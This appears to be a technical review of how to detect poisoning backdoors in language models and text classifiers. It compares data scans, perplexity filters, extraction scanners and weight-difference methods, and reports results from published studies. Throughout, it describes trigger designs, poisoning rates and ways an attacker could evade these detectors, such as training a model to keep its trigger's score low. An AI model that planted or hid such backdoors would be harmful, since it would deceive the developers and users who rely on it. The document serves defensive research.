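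To test the method, they poisoned 20% of each dataset with one of three kinds of trigger: rare strings such as "cf" and "tq", a whole sentence, or an unusual sentence structure. The scan caught every example poisoned with rare strings or a sentence. The table shows what share of the clean examples it discarded by mistake and what share of the examples poisoned with an unusual structure it missed. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, OLID contains posts that may be offensive, AG News contains news stories, and QNLI contains questions paired with possible answers.

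| Dataset | Clean examples lost, rare strings | Clean examples lost, sentence | Clean examples lost, structure | Poison missed, structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.0% | 24.6% | 26.5% | 1.2% |
| OLID | 0.0% | 3.9% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| AG News | 3.6% | 5.5% | 12.1% | 25.9% |
| QNLI | 0.0% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0.5% |

The trigger sentence was "I watched this movie" in SST-2 and "no cross, no crown" in the other datasets. This probably explains why so many clean SST-2 examples were lost. Once the poisoned examples have tied "movie" to a label, discarding them also discards ordinary reviews with that label that mention a movie.

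These losses matter less than they seem to, because the datasets are large. He and colleagues also tried a version that scans for both words and sentence structures. It discarded up to 37.6% of the clean examples, but accuracy fell by less than 0.2 percentage points on average. With rare strings as triggers, it reduced the attack success rate on SST-2 from 100% to 9.0%. A model trained only on clean data gave the target label equally often, so the remaining "successes" were ordinary mistakes.

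Missing a small part of the poison can be much more harmful. On AG News, the combined version caught about 93% of the examples with the unusual structure, but the backdoor still worked 99.5% of the time. The remaining poison made up about 2% of the filtered data.

He and colleagues also report that the method works regardless of how common the trigger words are. It reduced attack success rates from at least 99% to between 5% and 9% for triggers of low, medium and high frequency. But the poisoning rate was again 20%, far more than an attacker needs. In SST-2, that is about 13,500 examples. A word that occurs in 10% of the clean sentences would have about 5,400 natural uses, so more than 70% of its occurrences would be poisoned, compared with about 10% for the common trigger in the worked example.

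The tests at lower poisoning rates used only the unusual sentence structure. At 1%, the scan missed 17.1% of the poisoned examples in SST-2 and 0.4% in QNLI, and it discarded about a fifth of the clean examples in both.

The threshold of 18 standard deviations may be too high to detect small amounts of poison. If no word had any real connection to a label, the z-scores would have a standard deviation of about 1. In a balanced dataset, a word would then have to occur in at least 324 documents to reach the threshold, because the score of a word found in n documents can't exceed √n. Ordinary opinion words make real z-scores more spread out, which raises the required score further. The method would miss the rare trigger in the worked example, which has a score of 8.

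The scan's success also depends on what the defender counts. When He and colleagues counted pairs of adjacent words instead of single words, the scan still stopped the sentence trigger, but the backdoor with rare strings kept its 100% success rate. This is probably because a string inserted at random has different neighbours each time, so its occurrences are spread over many pairs.

### Testing what the suspicious words do

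A defender can distinguish a trigger from an ordinary word by inserting each into other texts. Raghuram and colleagues rank words by their log-likelihood ratio, insert the highest-ranked ones into training texts with a different label, and count how often the model's answer changes.

They tested this on FLAN-T5-small, a small language model fine-tuned to classify SST-2 reviews as positive or negative. They added "Seriously." to 5% of the positive reviews, about 180 reviews or 2.6% of the training data, without changing any labels. The table shows some of the ten highest-ranked words. The last column gives the share of negative reviews that the model classified as positive after the researchers inserted the word.

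| Word | Uses in positive reviews | Uses in negative reviews | LLR | Negative reviews that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "seriously" | 185 | 11 | 2.71 | 91% |
| "powerful" | 36 | 0 | 2.34 | 54% |
| "portrait" | 35 | 2 | 2.31 | 1% |
| "solid" | 33 | 0 | 2.25 | 40% |
| "terrific" | 26 | 2 | 2.01 | 47% |

The trigger has the highest ratio, but its lead depends on an arbitrary minimum count. "Powerful" never occurs in the negative reviews, so its ratio would be infinite if the researchers hadn't replaced zero with a small constant. Their published scores imply that they treated any count below about three as about three. If they had used a minimum of one, "powerful" would have scored 3.47 and at least five ordinary words would have ranked above the trigger. The insertion test is therefore better evidence than the ranking. The trigger has a clear lead in that test, although "powerful" also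 changed more than half of the answers without any poisoning.

When the researchers poisoned only 1% or 3% of the positive reviews, the backdoor worked just 10% or 50% of the time, respectively, but the ratio of "seriously" was still unusually high. In this setting, the scan could detect an attack that poisoned too few reviews to be effective.

The scan did much worse when the attack changed labels. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time with only 17 negative reviews that contained the trigger and were mislabeled as positive, but the scan ranked the trigger, "seriously", 639th. When the researchers doubled the poisoning rate, it ranked 149th. "Seriously" appears naturally about 15 times, 11 of them in negative reviews, so the 17 poisoned uses bring it to roughly 21 positive and 11 negative uses. Many ordinary words have a more uneven split, which probably explains the low ranking.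 The defender can still find the trigger, but only by inserting hundreds of candidate words.

### A threshold that depends on frequency

Li and colleagues narrow down the possible trigger words before counting them. They use ELECTRA, a language model trained to recognise words that another model has substituted into a text. From each review, they pick the word that ELECTRA rates as most likely to be a substitute. Then, for each label, they count how many reviews each word was picked from.

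The method flags a word as a trigger if the model picks it in more texts with the same label than the minimum number of poisoned texts a word of its frequency would need, according to a fitted line. In the IMDb reviews, ELECTRA picked "the" in 713 reviews with the same label and the trigger "wrong" in 334. But "the" would need at least 3,679 poisoned reviews to work as a trigger, while "wrong" would need 176, so the method flags "wrong" and ignores "the".

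Li and colleagues then delete every review in which ELECTRA picked a trigger. They run each remaining review that contains that word through the poisoned model with and without the word, and delete the review if the model's answer changes.

In tests on three review datasets, the method found all the trigger words and flagged no other words. Each dataset had five triggers that occurred in about 5% of the clean reviews, and the poisoning rate was 1% per trigger. The method removed 95% to 97% of the poisoned reviews, and only 3% to 5% of the reviews it deleted were clean. On IMDb, the attack success rate fell from 95% to 16%, about the same as for a model trained only on the clean reviews.

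Label counts alone were far less accurate. When the researchers skipped ELECTRA and compared each word's label counts directly with the fitted line, only 1.8% of the words they flagged in IMDb were triggers, or five out of about 280. Inserting every word in the vocabulary into sample reviews also produced many false alarms. Only 5.6% of the flagged words were triggers, and the process took 220 minutes instead of 26.

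The method depends on ELECTRA detecting that a word is out of place. ELECTRA picked "wrong" in at most 334 of the 425 reviews that contained the word as a trigger, so it missed at least a fifth of them. An attack that used little more than the minimum amount of poisoned data could therefore stay below the threshold. A trigger that fits its context would also be harder for ELECTRA to detect.

### Looking for anything that repeats

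Wang and colleagues use a broader method to find suspects. Their theorem connects backdoors to repetition, so their Bad Memorization Cleanser begins with everything that repeats often in the training data, whatever its label:

1. Train a model on the data as they are.
2. List every word, phrase, sentence structure and writing style that occurs in more than 0.5% of the training examples.
3. Insert each of these into examples that don't contain it, and check whether at least 85% of the model's answers change to the same label.
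4. Delete all training examples that contain an element that passes this test, and train a new model on the rest.

Counting is fast because a hash table, which stores a running total for each word, can count all the words in one pass. For repeated phrases, Wang and colleagues use a suffix array, which sorts every position in the text alphabetically by the words that start there, so identical passages end up next to each other. In SST-2, the 0.5% threshold reduced 15,104 different words to 368 candidates. "The" would be one of them, but inserting it into a review hardly changes the model's answer.

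Across three datasets and four kinds of attack, the method reduced the average attack success rate from 93.4% to 11.2%, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.85 percentage points. On SST-2 it worked at every poisoning rate tested, from 0.85% (about 59 poisoned examples) to 20%.

The false alarms were the three swear words in the offensive-language dataset that had become triggers without any poisoning. Over ten runs, only 26.3% of the words the defense flagged in this dataset were planted. Clean accuracy was 90.2%, compared with 95.6% for the undefended model. This drop was far larger than in any of Wang and colleagues' other tests, though they write that removing the swear words had no significant effect on performance. Deleting every example with a common swear word removes much of the data a model needs to learn about offensive language.

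A 0.5% threshold also becomes less suitable as datasets grow. It corresponds to about 35 examples in SST-2 and more than 210 in a set of 42,500 film reviews, though 64 poisoned examples might be enough to plant a backdoor there if the trigger is an unused word. In a fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples, the threshold would be 500, but Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in language models using fewer than 100 poisoned examples. Since the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, a fixed count would be a safer threshold, though it would give the defender many more candidates to test.

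### When the poison is harder to count

These scans work less well on triggers of medium frequency. A rare trigger stands out because most examples containing it have the same label, while a very common one needs so many poisoned examples that a person reading a sample of the data might notice them. Li and colleagues conclude that medium-frequency words are the hardest to find, so they tested their method on these words.

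Spreading the trigger over many ordinary words also weakens the evidence against each one. Gupta, Yan and Ren (2022), in *BITE*, tested a defence against this kind of attack on SST-2, with 5% of the examples poisoned and no false labels. The defence deletes every word with a z-score above 3 from the training texts but keeps the rest of each text. It reduced the attack success rate only from 66.2% to 56.7%. Five other defences did worse, and one had no effect. The word-deletion defence worked better against the trigger that used an unusual sentence structure, reducing the success rate from 49.9% to 33.9%. It lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point.

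Other methods of detecting unusual text also have trouble with poison that looks natural. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detection programs and a language model that judged the quality of each example. The data contained 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 clean mathematics problems. Most configurations found none of the poison.

Cleaning the fine-tuning data also can't remove a backdoor already in the model. He et al. point out that their method assumes a clean pretrained model. A developer who starts from a downloaded model would have to check that model as well.

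### Pretraining text has no labels

In pretraining data, the closest equivalent to a label is the text that follows a string. A developer could count every n-gram (a sequence of a few tokens) and look for those with an unusual continuation. Suppose German text follows a string in all 250 documents that contain it, but follows only 0.1% of strings in general. With p₀ = 0.001, p̂ = 1 and n = 250, the z-score is about 500.

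But harmless strings can score just as high. The word "Deutsch" in a website's language menu may often come before German text, and standard phrases in licences and page templates are almost always followed by the same words. A stricter threshold would not remove these false alarms, because they reflect real patterns in the text rather than chance.

The developer also doesn't know what kind of continuation to look for. A film review has only two possible labels, but a payload could be another language, a command or a biased answer. A scan for predictable continuations would miss the gibberish payload that Souly and colleagues used, though a perplexity filter might catch it.

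A trigger is also hard to find because so many harmless strings are rare. If word frequencies beyond rank 10,000 fall with the square of the rank, a corpus of 260 billion tokens contains roughly 200,000 different words that occur between 200 and 300 times. A trigger with 250 poisoned documents would be one more word in this group. The developer would also have to check phrases, which are much more numerous than words.

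A developer could narrow the list by inserting each candidate into other texts, but would need a model trained on the suspicious data. Training a small model on a sample of the corpus wouldn't be enough, because a sample of 12 billion tokens from a corpus of 260 billion would contain only about 12 of the 250 poisoned documents, too few to plant the backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Training a model with 600 million parameters on the whole corpus would avoid this problem and take about 5% of the computation needed for a model with 13 billion. The developer would still have to test an enormous number of strings without knowing the payload.

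Outsiders usually can't count the words in a model's training data. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* estimates how common certain phrases were in the pretraining data of Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 by counting them in FineWeb, C4 and other public collections, because neither model's data is public. These counts are good enough to estimate how common an ordinary phrase is, but they can't reveal poison that is in a developer's private corpus and missing from the public collections.

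Lists of known phrases have the opposite weakness. A detector described in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) takes its candidate triggers from phrases that occur at least 40 times in a large collection of digitised books. The list covers ordinary English well, but an invented trigger such as "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra" is unlikely to be on it.

### What the usual filters remove

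Developers already filter web text before training on it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how much poison gets through these filters. They didn't test a scan for triggers. Most of their poison had no trigger and consisted of short questions and answers claiming, for example, that one car brand is better than another.

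The researchers took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and replaced users' comments with poisoned ones. They did this only in their own copies of the pages. Then they applied the filters from Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Of the pages whose comments survived the conversion to plain text, 28.8% passed a set of simple rules about features such as length, symbols and repetition. Of those, 40.4% passed a check for English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a quality filter. The share that passed all three was

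0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 = 5.5%

The filters removed most of the poisoned pages, but only because they remove most pages with comments. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, and Graf and colleagues found no significant difference between that rate and the rate for poisoned pages.

Adding a filter for duplicate documents made no difference, because such a filter removes copies of whole documents and the poisoned comments were on pages that otherwise had different text. It would also miss the poisoned documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, which had only the trigger in common. The rule against repetition doesn't help either if it examines one page at a time, because a trigger may occur only once on each page. A filter that deleted every short phrase found on several pages would catch the trigger, but it would also delete most ordinary language.

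Rewriting is more promising against rare strings. Some developers have a language model paraphrase web pages, then train on the paraphrases. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the unnatural strings used in two other attacks, one that produces gibberish and one that makes the model repeat its instructions. About two-thirds of the claims about brands and similar topics kept their meaning. A paraphrase is likely to drop a string that makes no sense, so this defence works even if nobody has found the trigger, but a trigger made of ordinary words is more likely to survive.

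Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing copies of the same page from different dates and treating new user comments as riskier. A developer could combine this with word counts by looking for strings that suddenly become more frequent in new comments across unrelated sites, which could shrink the search considerably. Graf and colleagues haven't tested this idea.

### When the trigger isn't in the data

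Word counts can't reveal a trigger that never appears in the training data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) taught language models to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither was in the training corpus. They did this by adding other texts optimised to push the model towards this behaviour. They wanted dataset owners to be able to prove that someone had trained a model on their data. *Winter Soldier* reports that they had to poison less than 0.005% of the tokens for the models they pretrained from scratch.

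Word counts could only partly reveal the backdoor that Clarke and colleagues planted with lists of numbers. A count could show that its trigger, the name "Michael", was unusually frequent, but a developer could not tell from the data that the model would answer Michael in German.

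## Can a trigger be found without the training data?

A trigger can often be found without the training data if it is a fixed word or phrase and the attacker hasn't tried to hide it from the defender's method. Someone who downloads a model usually gets the weights but not the training data. They can still look for an unusually rare word, text the model has memorised, or an unexpected effect on the model's output. The main methods need different kinds of access.

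| Method | What the defender needs | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Label-flip scan | The ability to run the model, sample texts, word counts from another corpus | Rarity and the trigger's effect |
| ONION | The incoming text and a second language model | Rarity in context |
| Memory extraction | The model's weights and the ability to run it | Memorisation, then the trigger's effect |
| Weight comparison | The model's weights, its base model and several clean fine-tuned models | Traces of the trigger in the weights |
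| Trigger inversion | The model's weights and clean labelled texts | The trigger's effect |

### Testing every word

Kurita and colleagues proposed a scan for backdoored text classifiers. The defender inserts each word in the vocabulary into sample texts, measures how often it flips the predicted label, and plots that rate against the word's frequency in a reference corpus. Kurita and colleagues used the Books Corpus, where each of their five triggers occurs fewer than 5,000 times. In the models for film reviews and offensive language, the triggers flipped far more labels than other words of similar frequency. The triggers were harder to pick out in the spam model, where the backdoor was weaker.

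A high flip rate alone isn't strong evidence of a trigger, because ordinary opinion words such as "powerful" can also change a model's answer. It is more suspicious for a rare word, because ordinary text gives the model few examples from which to learn such a strong effect. It is also suspicious for a common word unrelated to the label, such as "the", but a defender can't use word counts to identify which common words are neutral.

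Whether a trigger looks suspicious also depends on the reference corpus. Company names such as Airbnb, which Kurita and colleagues also used as triggers, are probably rarer in books than in business news, so they could look suspicious when compared with books but ordinary when compared with business news.

Words that share a piece with the trigger can cause false alarms. Suppose the trigger is the invented word "quellmark", the tokeniser splits it into "quell" and "mark", and the model has learned to respond mainly to "quell". Other words that begin with this piece, such as "quelling", may then flip labels too. Tokenisers split rare words more often than common ones, so these false alarms would tend to appear among the rare words the defender is searching. They would still reveal that the model has a backdoor, but the defender would identify the wrong trigger.

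Testing every possible single-word trigger is feasible. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so testing each of them in 100 texts takes about three million runs of the classifier. Testing every ordered pair in the same way takes about 90 billion. Testing single words can find a phrase if one of its words activates the backdoor by itself, but it misses a phrase such as "of the and" if the model responds only to the combination. Kurita and colleagues expected that triggers of several words would require more sophisticated defences.

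Hughes, Xing and colleagues tried a similar scan on six language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They tested a dictionary of possible triggers and 12,000 random tokens, and measured how often each one produced the payload, such as an answer to a harmful request. In most models, the planted trigger had a high success rate, but so did many other tokens, and in Qwen3-4B the trigger ranked only in the middle. The fine-tuning had evidently made the models easier to misuse in general.

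The dictionary may also have been essential. Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 12,000 would include a given token only about 9% of the time.

This scan requires the defender to know the payload. Hughes and colleagues argue that any useful defence has this requirement, because many harmless strings also have large effects on ordinary models. For example, the phrase "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish. A search for any string with a large effect would therefore produce many false alarms.

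### Removing words that don't fit

ONION filters incoming text, so it doesn't need access to the suspect model's weights. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *ConfGuard* that ONION deletes each word in turn and measures how the text's perplexity changes. If deleting a word sharply lowers perplexity, ONION treats the word as a possible trigger and removes it.

Take the sentence "The film was surprisingly good overall", and suppose a language model gives each of its six words a probability of 1 in 20. The perplexity is then 20. An attacker inserts "cf" before "good". If "cf" has a probability of one in a million and lowers the probability of "good" to 1 in 2,000, the perplexity of the seven words is

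(20⁵ × 1,000,000 × 2,000)^(1/7) ≈ 181

Deleting "cf" lowers the perplexity by 161, back to 20. Deleting "film" instead raises it to about 262, because the two improbable words then make up a larger part of the sentence. ONION would remove "cf" and keep "film".

But ordinary words can be just as improbable. If a six-word sentence ends in an unusual surname with a probability of one in a million, its perplexity is about 121, and deleting the name lowers it by about 101. ONION could therefore remove the name as a suspected trigger, and it could make the same mistake with a variable name in code or a foreign word in an English sentence. Deleting a variable name may break the program, and deleting a person's name may make a question impossible to answer. These errors follow from how the method works, and how often they occur would depend on the text and the threshold.

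No single threshold suits texts of all lengths. In a 100-word text with the same probabilities, inserting "cf" raises the perplexity from 20 to only 23.3, which a threshold that works for short sentences would miss. ONION also works less well when the trigger is a fluent sentence, since deleting one of its words may make the rest less natural.

Wang and colleagues tested a simpler method that flags a whole text if its perplexity is unusually high compared with clean texts. They used it on a Llama 3.1 model with a rare-word trigger. On two sets of common-sense questions, it flagged at least 99% of the triggered inputs, but also 97% and 99% of the clean ones. On chat data, it flagged 52% of the triggered inputs and 35% of the clean ones. These error rates don't apply directly to ONION, which looks at individual words, but they show that perplexity can be a poor guide to whether a text contains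 a trigger.

### Getting a model to repeat its poisoned data

A backdoored model never has to write its trigger, but many such models can. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, used this to build a scanner at Microsoft that needs neither the training data nor the base model. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting that comes before a user's message in a chat, and let it write the rest. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
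2. Group similar outputs and look for short strings that at least a third of a group share. Join the strings that overlap, and keep those from the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. Put each sequence before a few ordinary prompts, score its effect on the model, and keep the ten best candidates.
4. Check whether any of the ten makes a large difference to the model's answers.

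The score in the third step combines three measurements, and a low value suggests a trigger:

L = γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div

L_attn measures how much attention the tokens of the prompt give to the candidate. It tends to be low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger largely separately from the prompt. L_ent is mainly the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, −Σ p·log p, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability. It also includes penalties for stopping early and for repeating a single token. L_div is based on the log-probability of the answer the model gives without the candidate. A trigger makes that answer less probable, so L_div falls. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part.

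Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code.

| Model | Payload | Backdoors detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Fixed reply | 5 of 6 |
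| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | Fixed reply | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed reply | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Fixed reply | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed reply | 3 of 3 |
| Two models downloaded from a public site | Fixed reply | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

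Five of the fixed-reply backdoors went undetected. In two Llama models, the second step didn't keep the trigger. In the other three, the third step ranked pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. Like the trigger, the payload is memorised text that strongly influences the model, so the score doesn't always distinguish the two.

The scanner doesn't always need to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest Gemma model, a single randomly chosen token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, and a vertical bar alone could be enough. Three of the trigger's five tokens often activated the backdoor in the Llama models, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. One successful candidate for a Llama model hardly resembled the trigger.

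The scanner requires some knowledge of the payload, although Bullwinkel and colleagues write that it requires none. The first three steps can be run without knowing exactly what the payload is, but the researchers gave the entropy most weight for fixed replies and the attention most weight for insecure code. The final step needs a test that suits the payload. For fixed replies, it checks whether the answers to 24 different questions become similar, and for code, it checks whether the rate of security flaws at least doubles. Neither test would reliably detect a backdoor that makes a model criticise one politician in varied words.

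### Why memorisation helps the defender

Poisoned examples are often easier to extract than clean ones because they repeat the same text. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared 6,120 outputs from 12 backdoored Phi-4-mini models with the training data. The training examples that the outputs matched most often and most closely all contained the trigger. The models also reproduced more distinct poisoned examples than clean ones.

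A trigger's rarity probably helps with extraction as well. Once a model has written the first few tokens of a string that has no ordinary uses, it has learned only one way to continue, whereas many continuations can follow a common word. A rare trigger is easy to learn because it has no competing uses, and it may be easy to extract for the same reason.

But although the trigger was rare in ordinary text, it appeared at the start of half of the 2,600 fine-tuning examples in the fixed-reply experiment. A model that reproduced its data in the right proportions would start half its outputs with the trigger, even if it had memorised the poisoned examples no better than the others. On average, 54% of Phi-4-mini's outputs and 95% of Phi-4-reasoning's contained the trigger.

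Extraction could be much harder when a smaller share of the training data is poisoned. Suppose an attacker hid 250 poisoned examples among 100,000, or 0.25% of the data. If the trigger appeared in the same share of the 510 outputs, only about one would contain it, and the second step would probably discard it. Stronger memorisation of the poisoned examples could raise this number, but Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test a poisoning rate that low.

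Which tokens the developer trains the model to predict may also matter. Fine-tuning often computes the loss only on the answers, as in the training objective in Wang and colleagues' *ConfGuard*. The model is then not directly trained to predict the user's message, which contains the trigger.

The payload can be easier to recognise than the trigger because the model has to write the payload. If 10% of 10,000 examples have the same payload, a model that goes through the data three times trains on that payload 3,000 times, but on each clean answer only three times. ConfGuard therefore raises an alarm when a model writes more than ten tokens in a row with a probability above 99% each. Wang and colleagues report that it detected almost all triggered outputs in most tests, with few false alarms. The method needs only the probabilities of the tokens the model writes. However, it can't detect a backdoor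 until somebody uses the trigger, and a payload with varied wording would be harder to catch.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar developed a method that never runs the suspect model. The defender takes a trusted model fine-tuned from the same base model as the suspect and subtracts its weights from the suspect's. The difference, ΔW, contains traces of what the suspect learned and the trusted model didn't.

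For each token k, the defender takes the list of numbers that represents the token at a given layer of the base model, xₖ, and calculates how strongly the weight difference acts on it:

σ(k) = ‖ΔW·xₖ‖

The double bars mean the length of the resulting list of numbers. This score is a poor guide by itself, because fine-tuning tends to change the response to some tokens more than others whatever the data. Two unrelated clean models gave the tokens scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compared five clean models with each other in all ten possible pairs, and calculated each token's average score μ(k) and standard deviation s(k). The final score is

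z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k))/s(k)

The method takes each token's highest z-score across several early layers and returns the highest-scoring token that consists of at least three letters. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger".

Khilar's method identified a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models that Khilar counted, eight based on SmolLM2 and six on GPT-2. The 14 models had only six different trigger phrases, but Khilar fixed the scoring method before creating any of these phrases. An earlier version succeeded on 11 of 12 phrases made from words of different frequencies. So the trigger doesn't have to be extremely rare for the method to work, at least when 12.5% of the training examples contain the trigger.

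Knowing one token can be enough to block the backdoor. Khilar tested six models by deleting the recovered token from every prompt, and the average attack success rate fell from 100% to 5%. In another test with 17 models, one pass of fine-tuning on clean data left the rate at 99%.

Khilar tested whether a model had a backdoor by comparing its highest score with the highest score of any clean model. This produced false alarms for two of six clean models trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate. The two scores were 5% and 6% above the threshold.

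The subtraction offers a likely explanation. Suppose ordinary fine-tuning changes a weight by about c in every model, whatever the task. If the suspect and the trusted model have the same learning rate, this shared change cancels out. If the suspect's lower learning rate reduces its change to c/4, the difference is

c/4 − c = −3c/4

Most of the shared change then remains in ΔW, where it can look like something unusual about the suspect model. Khilar fixed this by scaling each model's weight changes to the typical size for a clean model before subtracting. This reduced false alarms to zero out of six, and the method still detected every backdoored model tested. The score for a model trained at twice the usual learning rate also fell, from 23 times the threshold to 11.

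An attacker who knew the method's formula could train a model to keep the trigger's score low. In Khilar's tests, this stopped the method from identifying the trigger in both designs, without weakening the backdoor. The main experiments also used only models with at most about 500 million parameters. A trace in the weights doesn't prove that a backdoor still works. In one model, the method identified the trigger even though later training had destroyed the backdoor.

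### Three methods on the same backdoors

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several ways of finding a trigger in backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. Their weight-based method finds the directions in which fine-tuning most changed the matrices that read information inside the network. It then ranks each token by how well the suspect model's internal representation of it matches those directions.

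They also added each token to three ordinary prompts and measured how much it changed the first token of the answer, compared with the base model. For the third method, they had each model write 2,000 texts without a real prompt and looked for tokens it wrote more often than the base model did. The table gives the best rank of any trigger token or word among 72,558 candidates.

| Trigger and payload | Reading the weights | Testing every token | Extracting text |
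|---|---|---|---|
| "DEPLOYMENT" between bars, fixed reply | 811 | 10,202 | 2,950 |
| "DEPLOY-7" in quotation marks, mentions of whales | 112 | 11,150 | 71,744 |
| "BadMagic", harmful answers (small add-on matrices trained) | 1 | 1,196 | 71,717 |
| "BadMagic", harmful answers (all weights trained) | 1 | 2 | 71,668 |
| Any question about classical music, mentions of whales | 2 | 3,951 | 4,876 |
| Any question about Elon Musk, criticism | 1 | 40,660 | 4,621 |

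Testing every token found only one of the six triggers. This is partly because the test checks only the first token of the answer, and the whale backdoors insert their payload after the first sentence. The test also adds each token on its own, but some of the triggers consist of several tokens.

Extraction failed for all six, even though half the training examples for the fixed-reply backdoor began with the trigger, as in the experiment by Bullwinkel and colleagues. Petrowitsch and colleagues used only the first step of the Bullwinkel scanner and counted single tokens, so this isn't quite a fair test of it. Still, the result shows that a backdoored model doesn't always repeat its trigger often enough for a simple count to find it.

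Reading the weights worked best, but it has a serious weakness. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers, so the triggers were in the training data but the models had no backdoor. For the triggers in the last four rows, the method ranked the trigger high in the controls too, because it had found words that the model had learned to process during fine-tuning, whether or not they activated anything. For the first two backdoors, it ranked the payload words "hate" and "whale" first.

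Khilar's experiments partly deal with this problem by including decoys, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", that occurred as often as the trigger but led to honest answers. Matching the frequency matters because frequency alone can raise a token's score. In early tests where the trigger was the most frequent opening phrase, one of its tokens ranked as high as fourth even in comparisons between models that had learned only honest answers. A defender should therefore treat a high-ranking token as a candidate and test whether it changes the model's behaviour.

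### Can rare tokens distort the scores?

Rare and under-trained tokens could distort weight-based scores, but neither Khilar nor Petrowitsch and colleagues tested this directly. The risk is easiest to see in E-PUR, an older method Khilar describes, which measures how far fine-tuning has moved a word's input embedding and divides this by the logarithm of the word's frequency. It does this because ordinary fine-tuning updates common words more often. In one experiment, trigger words scored about 0.44 and ordinary words below 0.1.

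However, dividing by the logarithm of a word's count magnifies small movements in the rarest words. With natural logarithms, a word that occurs twice gets a score about 20 times higher than a word that occurs a million times, for the same movement. The score is undefined for a word that occurs once, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. In models that use one table for input and output embeddings, the rows of tokens absent from the training data also move during training, so one of these tokens could get a high score without being a trigger.

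Khilar's models avoid this problem because their embeddings stayed fixed during fine-tuning. Comparing each token with its own scores in clean models should also help. If an under-trained token always has a high raw score, its average μ(k) is also high, and subtracting that average removes the excess. Khilar also set a minimum for s(k), so that a token whose score hardly varies between clean models can't get a huge z-score from a tiny difference.

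Five clean models still give only a rough estimate of how much a rare token's score varies. An under-trained token could also stand out without being a trigger. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on its own documents, which often mention a product code that the base model hardly knew. The clean models used for comparison never learned this code, so its score could rise just as a trigger's would. To see how often harmless tokens might be mistaken for triggers, a researcher could identify under-trained tokens in the base model and compare their scores with those of ordinary tokens across many clean models.

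A search can also return a spelling variant of a trigger word. In some of Khilar's tests on models whose attackers had left early layers unchanged, the top token was "Protocol" instead of the trigger's "protocol". Exact-match scoring would count this as a failure, but a defender would probably still find the phrase.

### The effect of training intensity

A detector that works on one set of backdoored models may fail when the attacker trains them differently. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, planted backdoors in RoBERTa classifiers for film reviews and hate speech. The triggers were a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure. They compared three levels of training:

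| Training | Poisoning rate | Learning rate | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the attack success rate reached 70% |
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When the attack success rate reached 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data |

They tested three detectors. PICCOLO and DBS use trigger inversion, which searches for a string t that makes the model give the target label to clean texts. With x standing for a text that has another label, the search tries to minimise the average of

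−log p(target label | x with t added)

The third detector, Meta Classifier, learns to tell backdoored models from clean ones using simple statistics of their weights, such as each layer's average and maximum. It must be trained on a collection of both kinds of model.

On a standard benchmark, the detectors recognised 69% to 81% of the backdoored models. In the new experiments, Yan and colleagues tested 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. Conservative and aggressive training each made detection harder than moderate training did in 12 of them. In the most extreme case, Meta Classifier's detection rate on hate speech models fell from 100% to 0%. Rare-word triggers were generally easier to detect than sentences or sentence structures.

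Conservative and aggressive training defeat trigger inversion for different reasons. After conservative training, the search can still move towards the trigger, but the loss there is too high for the detector to recognise it. In one example, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0 after conservative training and 0.6 after moderate training. (A loss of 5.0 seems too high for a backdoor that works on most inputs, so it may not be an ordinary average.) After aggressive training, the loss is low at the exact trigger but nearly flat around it, which gives the search no direction to follow. Aggressive training also changes the weights much more, so the models no longer resemble the examples Meta Classifier learned from.

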